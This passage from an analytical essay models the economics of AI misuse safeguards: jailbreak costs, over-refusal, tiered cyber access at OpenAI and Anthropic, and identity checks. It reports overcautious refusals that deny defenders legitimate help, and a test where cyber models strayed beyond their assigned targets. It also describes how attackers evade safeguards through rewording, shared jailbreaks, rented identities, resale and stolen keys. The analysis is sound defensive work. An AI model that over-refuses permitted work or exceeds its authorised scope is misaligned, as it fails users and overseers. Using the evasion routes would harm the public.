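| No assistant | 0.4 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2 | 1.6 |
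| Safeguards double the time needed | 1 | 0.6 |
| Safeguards cost seven hours, once | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| Safeguards cost seven hours of every eight-hour day | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last row, novices would have so little time left that they would do better without the assistant. In the row above it, a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and then keeps working, and losing seven hours out of 800 makes almost no difference. How quickly developers fix jailbreaks can therefore matter more than how long the first one takes to find. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered, which could force attackers to start again.

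The developer also keeps testing after release, because outsiders may discover jailbreaks that its own team missed. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to pass the chosen limit. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. One month would be too slow if a few answers were enough to cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

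Their model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so novices still spend their 20 weeks even when safeguards have made success very unlikely. The decision rule above implies that many would not start, in which case the model overstates the risk. But the model also leaves out people who might try only because they heard about a working jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can measure red-team hours, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time people are willing to spend. The final estimate can be no more reliable than those guesses. Cautious guesses are safer, but the researchers warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

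### Hobbyists, sharing and automation

The decision rule fits an opportunist who wants one answer and has to do all the work of getting it. It fits hobbyists badly because they may enjoy the challenge and keep trying even when they are very unlikely to succeed. Most do no harm with the answer, but they make an attempted jailbreak weaker evidence of malice. If 50 of the 990 benign users try to jailbreak the assistant for fun and all ten malicious users also try, five in six of those trying are benign. Hobbyists may also publish what they find, and Clymer and colleagues warn that malicious novices could then use it.

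Sharing can make a jailbreak worth finding even when no single attacker would gain enough to cover the cost. If a jailbreak costs 50 to find and is worth 10 to each attacker, ten attackers could split the cost and pay 5 each, or a seller could charge each of them 6 and make a profit. To deter a seller, finding the jailbreak must cost more than the total gain of everyone who could use it before the provider fixes the weakness, which is 100 in this example. At an assumed $150 an hour, AISI's seven hours of expert work would cost about $1,050, or roughly $10 each for 100 buyers. Attackers who don't sell have some reason to wait for someone else to do the work, but hobbyists and sellers do not.

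Developers can compete for jailbreaks by paying bounties. In the example safety case, the developer rewards people who report jailbreaks and buys others on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A finder could also sell the same jailbreak to attackers, so a bounty helps mainly by letting the developer fix the weakness sooner.

Automation lowers the cost of each attempt. If that cost falls from 2 to 0.02, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.2%, so cutting the chance from 50% to 10% would deter nobody. Success can still be rare, as Gray Swan's automated attack on Claude Fable 5.1 showed. But a low success rate offers less protection when failed attempts cost almost nothing, though bans can raise that cost again.

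Deterrence also works least well on the attackers with the most to gain. Someone who values an answer at 1,000 will accept a loss of 2 to make an attempt if the chance of success is just over 0.2%. Attackers act on the chance they believe they have, so an overconfident one may try even when the real chance is too low. For catastrophic requests, a provider would be unwise to rely on deterrence and needs safeguards that still work when attackers try.

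### What over-refusal does to benign users

Benign users who meet a refusal also have to decide whether to try again. In the running example, a workaround that succeeds half the time is worth 0.5 to them. They will learn it if it takes less effort than that, and otherwise do without the answer or go elsewhere. In this model, over-refusal therefore makes some benign users leave and leads others to behave more like attackers.

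Both responses make the provider's problem harder. If 300 benign users leave and all ten malicious users stay, the base rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. Once more than 615 benign users have left, the base rate passes the 2.6% cut-off and the provider should refuse everyone who remains. That would presumably drive away more of them.

Rewording a refused request becomes weaker evidence of malice as more benign users learn to do it. Suppose that a provider refuses 1,000 users, 10 of them malicious, and that 80% of the malicious users and 1% of the benign ones reword their requests. About 45% of the people who reword are then malicious, and the provider has good reason to refuse them again. If 40% of benign users learn to reword, the malicious share drops to about 2%. The provider should then give partial answers to everyone who rewords, including the eight malicious users it could previously have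 refused.

The evidence for this prediction is incomplete. Kireyev found that refusals made users less likely to return to some models, which supports the part about leaving, but the data do not separate benign users from malicious ones. If attackers were quicker to switch to open-weight models, the base rate would fall instead. As for workarounds, benign users in Zheng, Morgan and colleagues' simulated conversations got more of the information they needed by explaining themselves after an unhelpful answer. The simulation cannot show how many real users learn to do this, or whether their rewording makes malicious users harder to detect.

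Anthropic may have the data for a better test, because it greatly reduced Fable 5's biology blocks after launch. If the prediction is right, biologists should have reworded their requests less often afterward, and rewording should have become a better sign of misuse.

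## Tiered access: letting users choose a level and its conditions

A biologist whose question Fable 5 blocked could reword it, go elsewhere or do without an answer. A provider can add another option by offering more than one level of access. The *default tier* is the access anyone gets, and the *verified tier* is the wider access given to users who pass a check. Tiers provide the menu that a refusal policy alone lacks, because users can choose whether to apply for the verified tier.

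### What the menu has to do

Suppose that the default tier gives partial answers to the running example's request and the verified tier gives full ones. Applying is a burden, which may include filling in forms, waiting, paying a fee and giving up some privacy. Moving up is worth 0.6 to a benign user, who gets 1 from a full answer and 0.4 from a partial one. It is worth up to 10 to a malicious user, depending on how useful they would find the partial answer. The menu separates the two types if it meets both incentive constraints:

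- For benign users, 0.6 × the chance of admission is more than the burden of applying.
- For malicious users, 10 × the chance of admission is less than the burden of applying.

A user's expected burden per admission is the burden of each attempt divided by the chance of being admitted. It must be at least about 17 times as high for malicious users as for benign ones, since 10 / 0.6 ≈ 17.

A good default tier makes this harder, because benign users who already get partial answers have less reason to apply. If the default tier refused the request, benign users would gain 1 by moving up, and a ratio of ten would be enough.

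### A uniform hurdle attracts the wrong users

The simplest condition is a burden that is equal for everyone and guarantees admission, such as a fee. It cannot admit only benign users, because it would have to be both below 0.6 for them to apply and above 10 to deter malicious users. If it is below 0.6, everyone applies, and if it is between 0.6 and 10, only malicious users do.

With a burden of 2, for example, the 990 benign users keep their partial answers, worth 396, and the ten malicious users accept the burden to get full answers and do 3,000 of harm. The net result of −2,604 is worse than the −2,010 from answering everyone in full. A provider that understood this would refuse anyone who accepted the burden. Nobody would then accept it, and everyone would be back on the default tier. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee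 access to its most permissive cyber model, which is sensible for the same reason.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, prove a similar result about people who look for security flaws. In their model, good hackers report flaws so that someone can fix them, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Hackers choose between an open system, which takes no effort to examine, and a closed one, which does. The first to find a flaw gets a reward, and bad hackers generally gain more from being first than good ones do.

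A hacker picks the closed system if the increase in the chance of winning there, multiplied by the reward, is more than the effort of examining it. Suppose the closed system raises the chance by 30 percentage points because fewer people are looking, and examining it takes effort worth 2. A bad hacker with a reward of 10 gains 3, so they pick the closed system. A good hacker with a reward of 5 would gain only 1.5, so they stay with the open system.

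Park and Park prove, for two hackers and two systems, that whoever finds a flaw is more likely to be bad in the closed system than in the open one. The result requires the bad hackers' reward to be at least twice the effort, since otherwise the closed system may not be worth examining. It extends to many hackers with different skills and motivations. With enough hackers, and if bad ones are sufficiently over-represented among the most motivated, the closed system is also more likely overall to be compromised by a bad hacker. The proof does not automatically extend to cases where even open systems require a little effort from every hacker.

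Hackers in the model race each other, and some choose the closed system to avoid the crowd. Users of a tiered assistant do not compete for its answers, and they apply to the verified tier because the answers there are better. But in both cases, people with more to gain are more willing to accept a burden, and this is enough to select the wrong people.

Burdens can also select the right people. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that a welfare programme may reach the needy better if applicants must complete a tedious process. Suppose that some aid is worth 100 to a poor applicant and 20 to a richer one, and that queuing for it is as bad as losing 30. Only the poor applicant will queue. The time spent queuing is wasted, but the queue can be worthwhile if it keeps enough aid from going to people who don't need it. This works because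 the intended recipients value the aid most. With a single dangerous answer, the people who value it most are the ones the provider wants to exclude, so a queue would select them instead.

The selection can improve when one application covers many requests. A defender who gains 0.6 from each full answer would accept an application burden of 12 if they expected more than 20 answers, while an attacker who wants a single answer worth 10 would not. A heavy one-off application could separate working professionals from opportunists, but it would also exclude the developer who needs help once a year, and it would not stop a criminal group with a long list of targets.

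### Using a check instead of a burden

If the burden is the same for both types, the provider needs a check that malicious users usually fail. When applying takes effort worth 0.5, malicious users are deterred from applying only if their chance of admission is under 5%. The table gives the limits for other burdens. Its last column assumes that the provider admits every benign user and that the ten malicious users stay on the default tier with partial answers.

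| Burden of applying | Benign users apply if their chance of admission is above | Malicious users stay away if their chance is below | Net benefit if sorting is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 1% | 741 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 3% | 543 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 5% | 345 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 6% | 246 |

An application burden of 0.6 cancels everything benign users gain from the better answers, so the provider nets 246, the same as without tiers. A lighter application is much better for benign users but requires a stricter check.

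Making the application more onerous to discourage malicious users usually does more harm than good. Suppose that the check admits 3% of malicious applicants. At a burden of 0.5, none of the ten malicious users apply, and the provider nets 345. At a burden of 0.1, all ten apply and 0.3 of them get in on average, but the provider nets about 655. The heavier application prevents about 86 of harm but takes 396 from the 990 benign users.

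The provider could also punish failed applicants, for instance by closing their accounts. If the punishment is equivalent to a loss of 2, malicious users facing a burden of 0.5 will stay away as long as their chance of admission is below about 21%, rather than 5% without punishment. But if the check wrongly rejects one benign applicant in 20, applying is no longer worthwhile for benign users. Their expected gain falls to 0.57, and subtracting 0.1 for the risk of punishment leaves 0.47, which is less than the burden.

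Some evidence is much easier for honest users to provide than for malicious ones. An established security researcher can cite a record of reporting flaws in minutes, while an attacker without one might need months of useful work to build it. The drawback is that honest newcomers have no record either.

The provider can also make the verified tier less useful to attackers by leaving out help that mainly serves attacks. Moving up might then be worth only 2 to a malicious user, who would not apply if the chance of admission were below 25%. Benign users would still apply as long as the tier was worth more than 0.9 to them. Insurers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model similarly limit the cheap contract's cover to put off high-risk customers.

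Malicious users can also try to jailbreak the default tier instead of applying for the verified one. If that gets them the full answer with less trouble, the verified tier's check hardly matters. To address this, Wybitul suggests removing sensitive knowledge from the main model and putting it in separate modules that only authorised users can activate. An attacker who stopped a module from activating to avoid detection would also lose access to its knowledge. The idea is still theoretical.

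### Is optional verification always better than refusal?

Wybitul's broader proposal would sort an assistant's outputs into categories and require different evidence from users for each. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, instructions for gene editing with CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Experts would break a dangerous project, such as growing a hazardous pathogen, into parts like procurement, cultivation and purification, and judge how often each part serves harmless work. Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing precursors as well as finished weapons.

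Wybitul claims that verification can be a strict improvement if the provider asks for it only when it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can then either accept the refusal or verify themselves to get an answer. The provider can set requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, so safety need not decline.

The claim about legitimate users is sound, because an extra option they can ignore cannot make them worse off if nothing else changes. The claim about safety depends on the numbers. Suppose the provider refuses all 1,000 users, then offers full answers to those who verify, at a burden of 0.5 each. If all 990 benign users apply and pass, they gain 495, which outweighs the harm as long as fewer than 16.5% of the ten malicious users pass. If only 100 benign users apply and pass, they gain 50, and no more than about 1.7% of the malicious users can pass before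 the harm outweighs the gain. Deterring most adversaries may therefore not be enough, particularly when a single misuse would be catastrophic.

The claim also depends on what the provider would have done without verification. In the running example, it would have given everyone a partial answer. Wybitul's system refuses grey-area requests by default, so a benign user who finds verification too burdensome would get nothing instead of the partial answer. Someone with a burden of 0.8 would verify and end up with 0.2, half of what they had before. Wybitul acknowledges this kind of loss, writing that even a perfect system would make the assistant less useful when providers start requiring verification for knowledge that was previously open.

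A provider may also start refusing more requests once it has a verified tier to send people to, because it can assume that anyone with a good reason still has access. The requests that "would otherwise be refused" then include some that it used to answer.

Wybitul reports that commercial identity checks cost under $2 per user, charged once, which suggests that the burden would be small. But this figure covers only the provider's expense, not the user's time or any reluctance to attach a name to sensitive questions. A $2 fee also wouldn't stop an attacker. Wybitul expects identity checks to work mainly by leaving a trail for investigators, which deters people who fear being caught.

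The other figure is an estimate, based on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude, that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries to an assistant. This is an upper limit for that subject because it assumes compulsory verification with deliberately crude targeting. But these queries probably come from a small group. If 2% of users sent all of them, and every user sent the same number of queries in total, the requirement would cover more than 40% of that group's queries. However, a researcher who verifies once may have no further trouble, so the share of queries overstates the burden on frequent users.

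### What happens to users who stay behind

When benign users move to a higher tier, the base rate of malicious users on the default tier rises, just as it does when refusals drive benign users away from the assistant. If the ten malicious users stay on the default tier, its best response changes from a partial answer to a refusal once more than about 615 of the 990 benign users have moved up, even though the users who remain have not changed their behavior.

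If the default tier refuses, more benign users will also accept the burden of applying, because moving up is worth 1 to them instead of 0.6. If that burden varies evenly from 0 to 1.5 across the 990 benign users, and the check stops all malicious ones, there are two stable outcomes.

| | Default tier gives partial answers | Default tier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign users who verify | 396 | 660 |
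| Benign users who stay behind | 594 | 330 |
| Malicious share of the default tier | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Gain to benign users, after their burdens | 515 | 330 |
| Harm | 150 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 365 | 330 |

In each column, the default tier's response is best for the people who remain there, because 1.7% is below the 2.6% cut-off and 2.9% is above it. A provider that starts with refusals and then studies its traffic would conclude that refusing was right, even though partial answers would do more good overall. It can avoid this mistake by estimating how users would respond to a different default before it sets the rules.

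*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyze a more extreme version of this process, in which sellers can prove how good their products are. Suppose that five products are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average of 3, so the sellers of the two best products prove their quality. The remaining products are worth 2 on average, so the seller of the product worth 3 does the same. This continues until only the seller of the worst product is left, with nothing to gain from disclosure. Buyers therefore assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst product.

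If verification were no burden and every benign user could pass, the same thing would happen here. All 990 would verify, and the provider could safely refuse everyone else. But this reasoning fails when verification is a burden or honest people lack the required proof. Students, hobbyists and researchers in countries without the right certificates may stay on the default tier for reasons unrelated to their intentions. In the right-hand column of the table, about 97% of refused users are benign. Wybitul recognises the problem with certificates and proposes that providers review such cases by hand while working with regional authorities on a better solution.

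### OpenAI's cyber tiers

Providers have developed tiers furthest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels and showed how each responded to the same prompts. One prompt asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Another asked the model to test the exploit by running a harmless command on a live server.

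| Level | Intended work | Request for the exploit | Request to test it on a live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | General use and software development | Blocked, or answered with safe alternatives such as a scanner for affected versions | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as checking code and analysing malware | Wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on | Declined, and offered to help check systems the user owns |
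| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Not shown | Wrote the attack workflow and broke into a test service |

Identical prompts got different responses depending only on the user's level of access. No content classifier could produce that difference. The safe alternatives given at the default level are partial answers. They would help a company find out whether the flaw affects it, but not confirm that a repair works.

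When the default model blocked the request for the exploit, the refusal message included instructions for applying for trusted access. This is a good time to offer other access levels, because a user who has just been refused knows how much they would gain from a higher one. The message also suggested rephrasing the request if the block seemed wrong. That may help honest users who worded their request badly, but it also encourages people to reword blocked requests as attackers do, which makes rewording weaker evidence of malice.

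Users who moved up to GPT-5.5-Cyber got a model that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, and that was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The middle level still blocked credential theft, stealth techniques, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. These limits greatly restrict attackers but have little effect on defenders, so they help to separate the two, as long as the model can tell whose system it is working on.

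OpenAI also attached conditions to membership. Individuals who wanted the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. According to its help page, OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, intended work and workspace. Members must use that workspace only for internal security work, test only systems they own or have permission to test, and not share or resell their access. Without the ban on resale, one verified member could serve many unverified customers. The ban also excludes some honest businesses, such as a security company that wants to build the model into a product for its clients.

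OpenAI considers the applicant's honesty, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. In terms of the running example, it tries to admit people for whom the benefit of a full answer is unusually high, which makes a given rate of mistaken admissions easier to justify.

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it calls Daybreak Access, into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across leading models. Blue gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber for confirming exploits and more advanced research.

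OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports an internal test of how often its models completed advanced requests at each access level. The requests involved tasks such as chaining exploits together and bypassing login systems. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

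Blue access made almost no difference for these requests, so the effective choice was between the default tier and Red. Since Blue had already removed the system-level guardrails, the remaining refusals probably came from the model's own training. However, the test covered advanced, mostly offensive tasks, and Blue may make much more difference to everyday defensive work. A middle tier that helps with defensive work but adds little for offensive tasks suits the menu well, because an attacker gains little by lying to get into it.

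The most recent addition is GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that selected Red customers got it first and the rest were due to get it over the following weeks. OpenAI also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red, created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and gave individual researchers and more organisations early access to its Astra model through Blue.

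Unlike the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, this model is more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI says that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, and an early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. But testers at Irregular found the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. The more capable the model is, the more admission is worth to both benign and malicious users, and the more harm each mistaken admission does. OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities as Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

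OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In a test that surrounded the assigned task with easy but forbidden targets, Riley reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, the rate fell to zero. This is reassuring about the risk of the model straying on its own, but the user still states the scope, so a malicious member could list a victim's server as an authorised target. OpenAI also requires by default that requests through its programming interface come from networks it has approved, which is harder to get round.

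### Anthropic's cyber tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) says that the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. Anthropic previously ran two programmes for defenders. One gave access to Claude Mythos, its most cyber-capable family of models, to organisations that secure critical software. The other gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic has now combined the two programmes into three tiers. Todd describes these tiers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, written for the trade publication SecureWorld.

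| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reported flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised penetration testing | Organisations only | A few weeks |
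| Specialized Access | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Verified organisations authorised to test such systems | Jointly with the US government |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1 and require data retention, so members choose mainly between degrees of blocking. Red Team Access still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. The organisations from the earlier Mythos programme, Project Glasswing, move into the Specialized tier, which Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes as reserved for a small group.

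Having several tiers spares many defenders unnecessary review. A hospital that wants to analyse malware can apply for Defense Access and expect a reply within days, without going through the longer review for penetration testers. Individuals need a record of reported flaws, which honest researchers can provide much more easily than attackers can.

The waiting time is less well targeted. A wait of several weeks makes access nearly worthless to a security team responding to an attack, while a patient attacker may lose little. Defenders can avoid this by applying before they need help, but the small organisations that have given the least thought to security are probably the least likely to do so. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which also excludes independent testers, however good their records.

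Anthropic tested the boundaries between tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Todd reports that the safeguards on the generally available model stopped every attack at its opening prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attacks. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model carried out 34 of 50 attacks, the same success rate as without safeguards.

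These results show that the tiers differ, and that the important step for offensive work is from Defense to Red Team Access. With only 50 trials, Defense Access's true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. The four trials it did not block may have failed for other reasons, but a malicious member could also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of getting past the safeguards, a member who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

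The results do not show whether the right users are in each tier. CyScenarioBench measures what the model does at a given level of access, and its figures would be the same if half of the members were malicious. OpenAI's completion rates have the same limitation. Testing whether users have sorted themselves would require knowing how many malicious users applied and got in, and how many honest ones were rejected or never applied. CyScenarioBench also contains only attacks, so a perfect blocking rate on the default tier does not show how often that tier turns away defenders.

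There is better evidence that some members use their access well. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and more than 33,000 flaws have been rated critical or high severity. These counts come from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But Anthropic chose those partners because they secure important software, so their success is weak evidence of how the wider group that can now apply would use its access.

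Defenders also need the flaws they find to be fixed. Todd cites an analysis of a separate set of 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of them (0.8%) as fixed, though many of the others had not yet reached the ledger, so the real share may be higher. If repairs remain this slow, moving to a higher tier may be worth less to defenders than the number of discoveries suggests, and fewer will take on the burden of applying. Park and Park similarly suggest that good hackers may gain less from reporting a flaw when it is less likely to be fixed, which they expect to strengthen the selection in favour of bad hackers.

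## Verification: what a check proves and whom it lets through

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on what their models do at each level of access, but the value of a verified tier also depends on who gets into it. The provider most wants to know what applicants will do with the answers, but it can't learn that directly from any check.

### Identity, affiliation, authorisation and intent

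A check might try to establish any of four things:

- *Identity*: the applicant is the person they claim to be.
- *Affiliation*: the applicant works for the organisation they name.
- *Authorisation*: someone entitled to decide has approved the particular task.
- *Intent*: the applicant will use the answer for the purpose they state.

Somebody other than the applicant can confirm identity, affiliation and authorisation. A government knows whose passport it issued, a university knows whom it employs, and the owner of a server knows whether they agreed to a penetration test. Nobody can confirm intent in this way, because it concerns something the applicant has not done yet and may change after the check. The provider has to infer intent from facts it can confirm, and some malicious users will pass each check without faking anything.

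| What the provider checks | Who can confirm it | Malicious users who pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The government that issued the document | Anyone willing to apply under their own name |
| Affiliation | The employer or university | Insiders, and staff of an organisation that itself means harm |
| Authorisation | The owner of the system, or the committee that approved the experiment | People who go beyond what the owner or committee approved, or whose approver wants the harm |

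OpenAI's *Request access* page for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, covers parts of all four. Applicants complete a government ID check and supply basic business information. Their organisation must give access only to people with a "defined, approved need", which leaves authorisation largely to the customer. The organisation must also be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, which is as close as the page comes to checking intent. Applicants certify that their answers are accurate. OpenAI can compare those answers with the organisation's record, but it can't verify statements about future use in advance.

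Verifying a user's identity does not establish their intent. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic's report on operations it had disrupted, describes nine accounts that the company linked to a small team of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. A passport check on the freelancers would have given the same result whether they were doing ordinary work or building the drone software.

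### How strict the check has to be

Suppose that 200 of the 990 benign users in the running example are professionals who apply for the verified tier and pass, and that all 10 malicious users apply too. Everyone who is not admitted keeps the partial answer. Full answers add 0.6 for each of the 200 professionals, or 120 in all, and each malicious user who gets in does an extra 285 of harm. If a share *m* of the malicious users pass, full answers in the verified tier beat partial ones when

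120 > 2,850*m*, which means that *m* is below about 4.2%.

The limit rises with the number of benign members, because their gains have to cover the harm.

| Benign users who pass | Highest tolerable pass rate for the 10 malicious users |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 4.2% |
| 500 | 10.5% |
| 990 | 21% |

A stricter check can therefore make things worse. If 4% of malicious applicants pass, the gain from the tier with 200 professionals exceeds the extra harm by 6. Suppose the provider tightens the check so that only 3.5% of malicious applicants pass, but 50 of the professionals fail. The gain falls to 90 and the extra harm to about 100, so the tier now does more harm than good.

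These are averages, and 4.2% of ten people is 0.42 people. The tier has a net benefit only because, most of the time, no malicious user gets in. One who does causes 285 of extra harm, enough to cancel the gains of 475 honest members. The burden of applying also matters when a provider decides whether to open the tier. If verifying imposes a burden of 0.3 on each professional, their gain is halved and the limit drops to 2.1%.

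A provider can test its check by paying people to apply with false papers. If 70 independent attempts all fail, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.2% of such attempts would succeed. Testing a check this way is easier than measuring how many disguised requests a classifier misses, but the testers can only try the tricks they know.

Rejected applicants may also reapply under another name. A check that passes 2% of malicious applicants is strict enough if each applies once or twice. By the third try, nearly 6% of them will have passed, so the provider needs a way to recognise people it has already rejected.

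### Whom to check

Checks take money and time, so a provider also has to decide when they are worthwhile. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses a similar problem in lending. A borrower knows how much a project earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If the lender believed every report, all borrowers would report a loss, but auditing everyone would waste money on those who can pay in full.

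When the lender must either always or never audit a given report, the best contract sets a fixed repayment. The lender audits only borrowers who say they cannot meet it, and takes all the earnings the audit finds. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 100, the repayment is 40 and an audit costs 5. A borrower who earned 70 gains nothing by claiming to have earned 10, because the claim triggers an audit. The lender audits 40% of borrowers and spends an average of 2 per loan, instead of the 5 it would spend if it audited everyone. Townsend also found that auditing only some of the low reports, at random, can cost even less.

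For an AI provider, the equivalent is to check users only when the result is likely enough to change how the provider responds. In the example of the classifier that flags 9 of the 10 malicious users and 49.5 of the 990 benign ones, the provider refuses everyone flagged and answers the rest in full. The provider could add a perfect check with a burden of 0.5 per person, counting both its own expense and the user's trouble.

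| Whom the provider checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 640.5 |
| Flagged users only | about 661 |
| Everyone | 490 |

Checking everyone is worse than checking nobody, because the provider must check more than 940 unflagged users to find one malicious person. It is the best policy only if the burden of each check is less than about 0.32. When requests are less dangerous, even a check with a very small burden may not be worthwhile. If each misuse caused 3 units of harm instead of 300, giving all 1,000 users full answers would produce a net value of 960, so a perfect check could add at most 30, or 0.03 per person.

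Flagged users are the best ones to check, but mistakes in checking them also do the most damage, because about 15% of flagged users are malicious. If each check costs 0.5, the provider gains from checking flagged users only if fewer than 0.75% of the malicious ones pass. A check that is good enough for a tier full of professionals may be far too weak as an appeal against a classifier's refusal.

When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can already require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This policy resembles Townsend's rule, but a lender's audit reveals the income that the lender wanted to know about, whereas an identity check gives Anthropic a name without showing whether the user is malicious.

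### How attackers get past checks

Most of the evasion that Anthropic documents involved ordinary accounts, which face only light checks. Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which only vetted customers can use. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it noticed, and attackers had easier ways to get help.

#### False and rented identities

Proxy services that resell Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 such accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A network that Moonshot used had 5,380 accounts. The need for new identities cannot have been much of an obstacle to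 operators who could replace them in these numbers.

Comparing a live face with a passport makes this harder, because a stolen scan is no longer enough. But a real person can still take the check for a fee and hand over the account. In the running example, a malicious user would pay almost 10 for such an account, so the check fails if anyone will take the risk for less. The operators of a dating-app fraud in Anthropic's report used a similar service, hiring real people for live video calls so that users would think the AI personas they were chatting with were real.

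#### Resale

The 4.2% limit applies only if each malicious user has to pass the check separately. If whoever passes sells access to all the others, all ten get in, and the limit on each applicant's chance of passing falls to about 0.43%. Anthropic found one reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. OpenAI's ban on resale in its cyber programme is therefore essential to the check, but OpenAI still has to detect violations.

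#### Compromised accounts

An attacker can also steal access from an honest user who has passed the check. Anthropic describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of the group ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys from companies they broke into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even with a flawless check, the verified tier in the example would do more harm than good if attackers controlled more than about one in 475 accounts.

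This is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that individuals using its most permissive cyber models must protect their accounts against phishing. A hardware security key does this well because it responds only to the genuine website, so someone who steals a password through a fake login page still can't log in. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI makes organisations responsible for protecting their systems against account compromise and for promptly removing access that people no longer need. But the extortionists stole the keys that programs use to reach a model, and a hardware security key does not protect those. Restricting them to approved networks, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, addresses that weakness more directly.

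#### Insiders and genuine credentials

An insider can pass verification because their name and job are real, and they often have permission to use the model. OpenAI's requirements for GPT-Rosalind include controls against insider misuse, a process for reporting misconduct and a named person accountable for safety. These requirements make the employer responsible for policing its staff, whom it sees much more of than OpenAI does. They help only if the employer wants to prevent the misuse.

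A genuine record can also mislead, because it proves skill and some past cooperation but not good intentions. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the affiliate had the kind of history that Anthropic accepts from individual applicants to its Defense Access tier.

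#### What banks and DNA suppliers can teach

Error rates from banks' identity checks, or from the customer screening done by companies that make DNA to order, would apply only partly to an AI provider. If a bank's check accepts 1% of people with forged documents, an AI provider using the same check would also stop 99% of forgers, but almost none of the malicious users with valid passports. If one of the ten malicious users in the example applied under their own name and the other nine used forged documents, the expected pass rate for malicious users would be about 11%, above the 4.2% limit.

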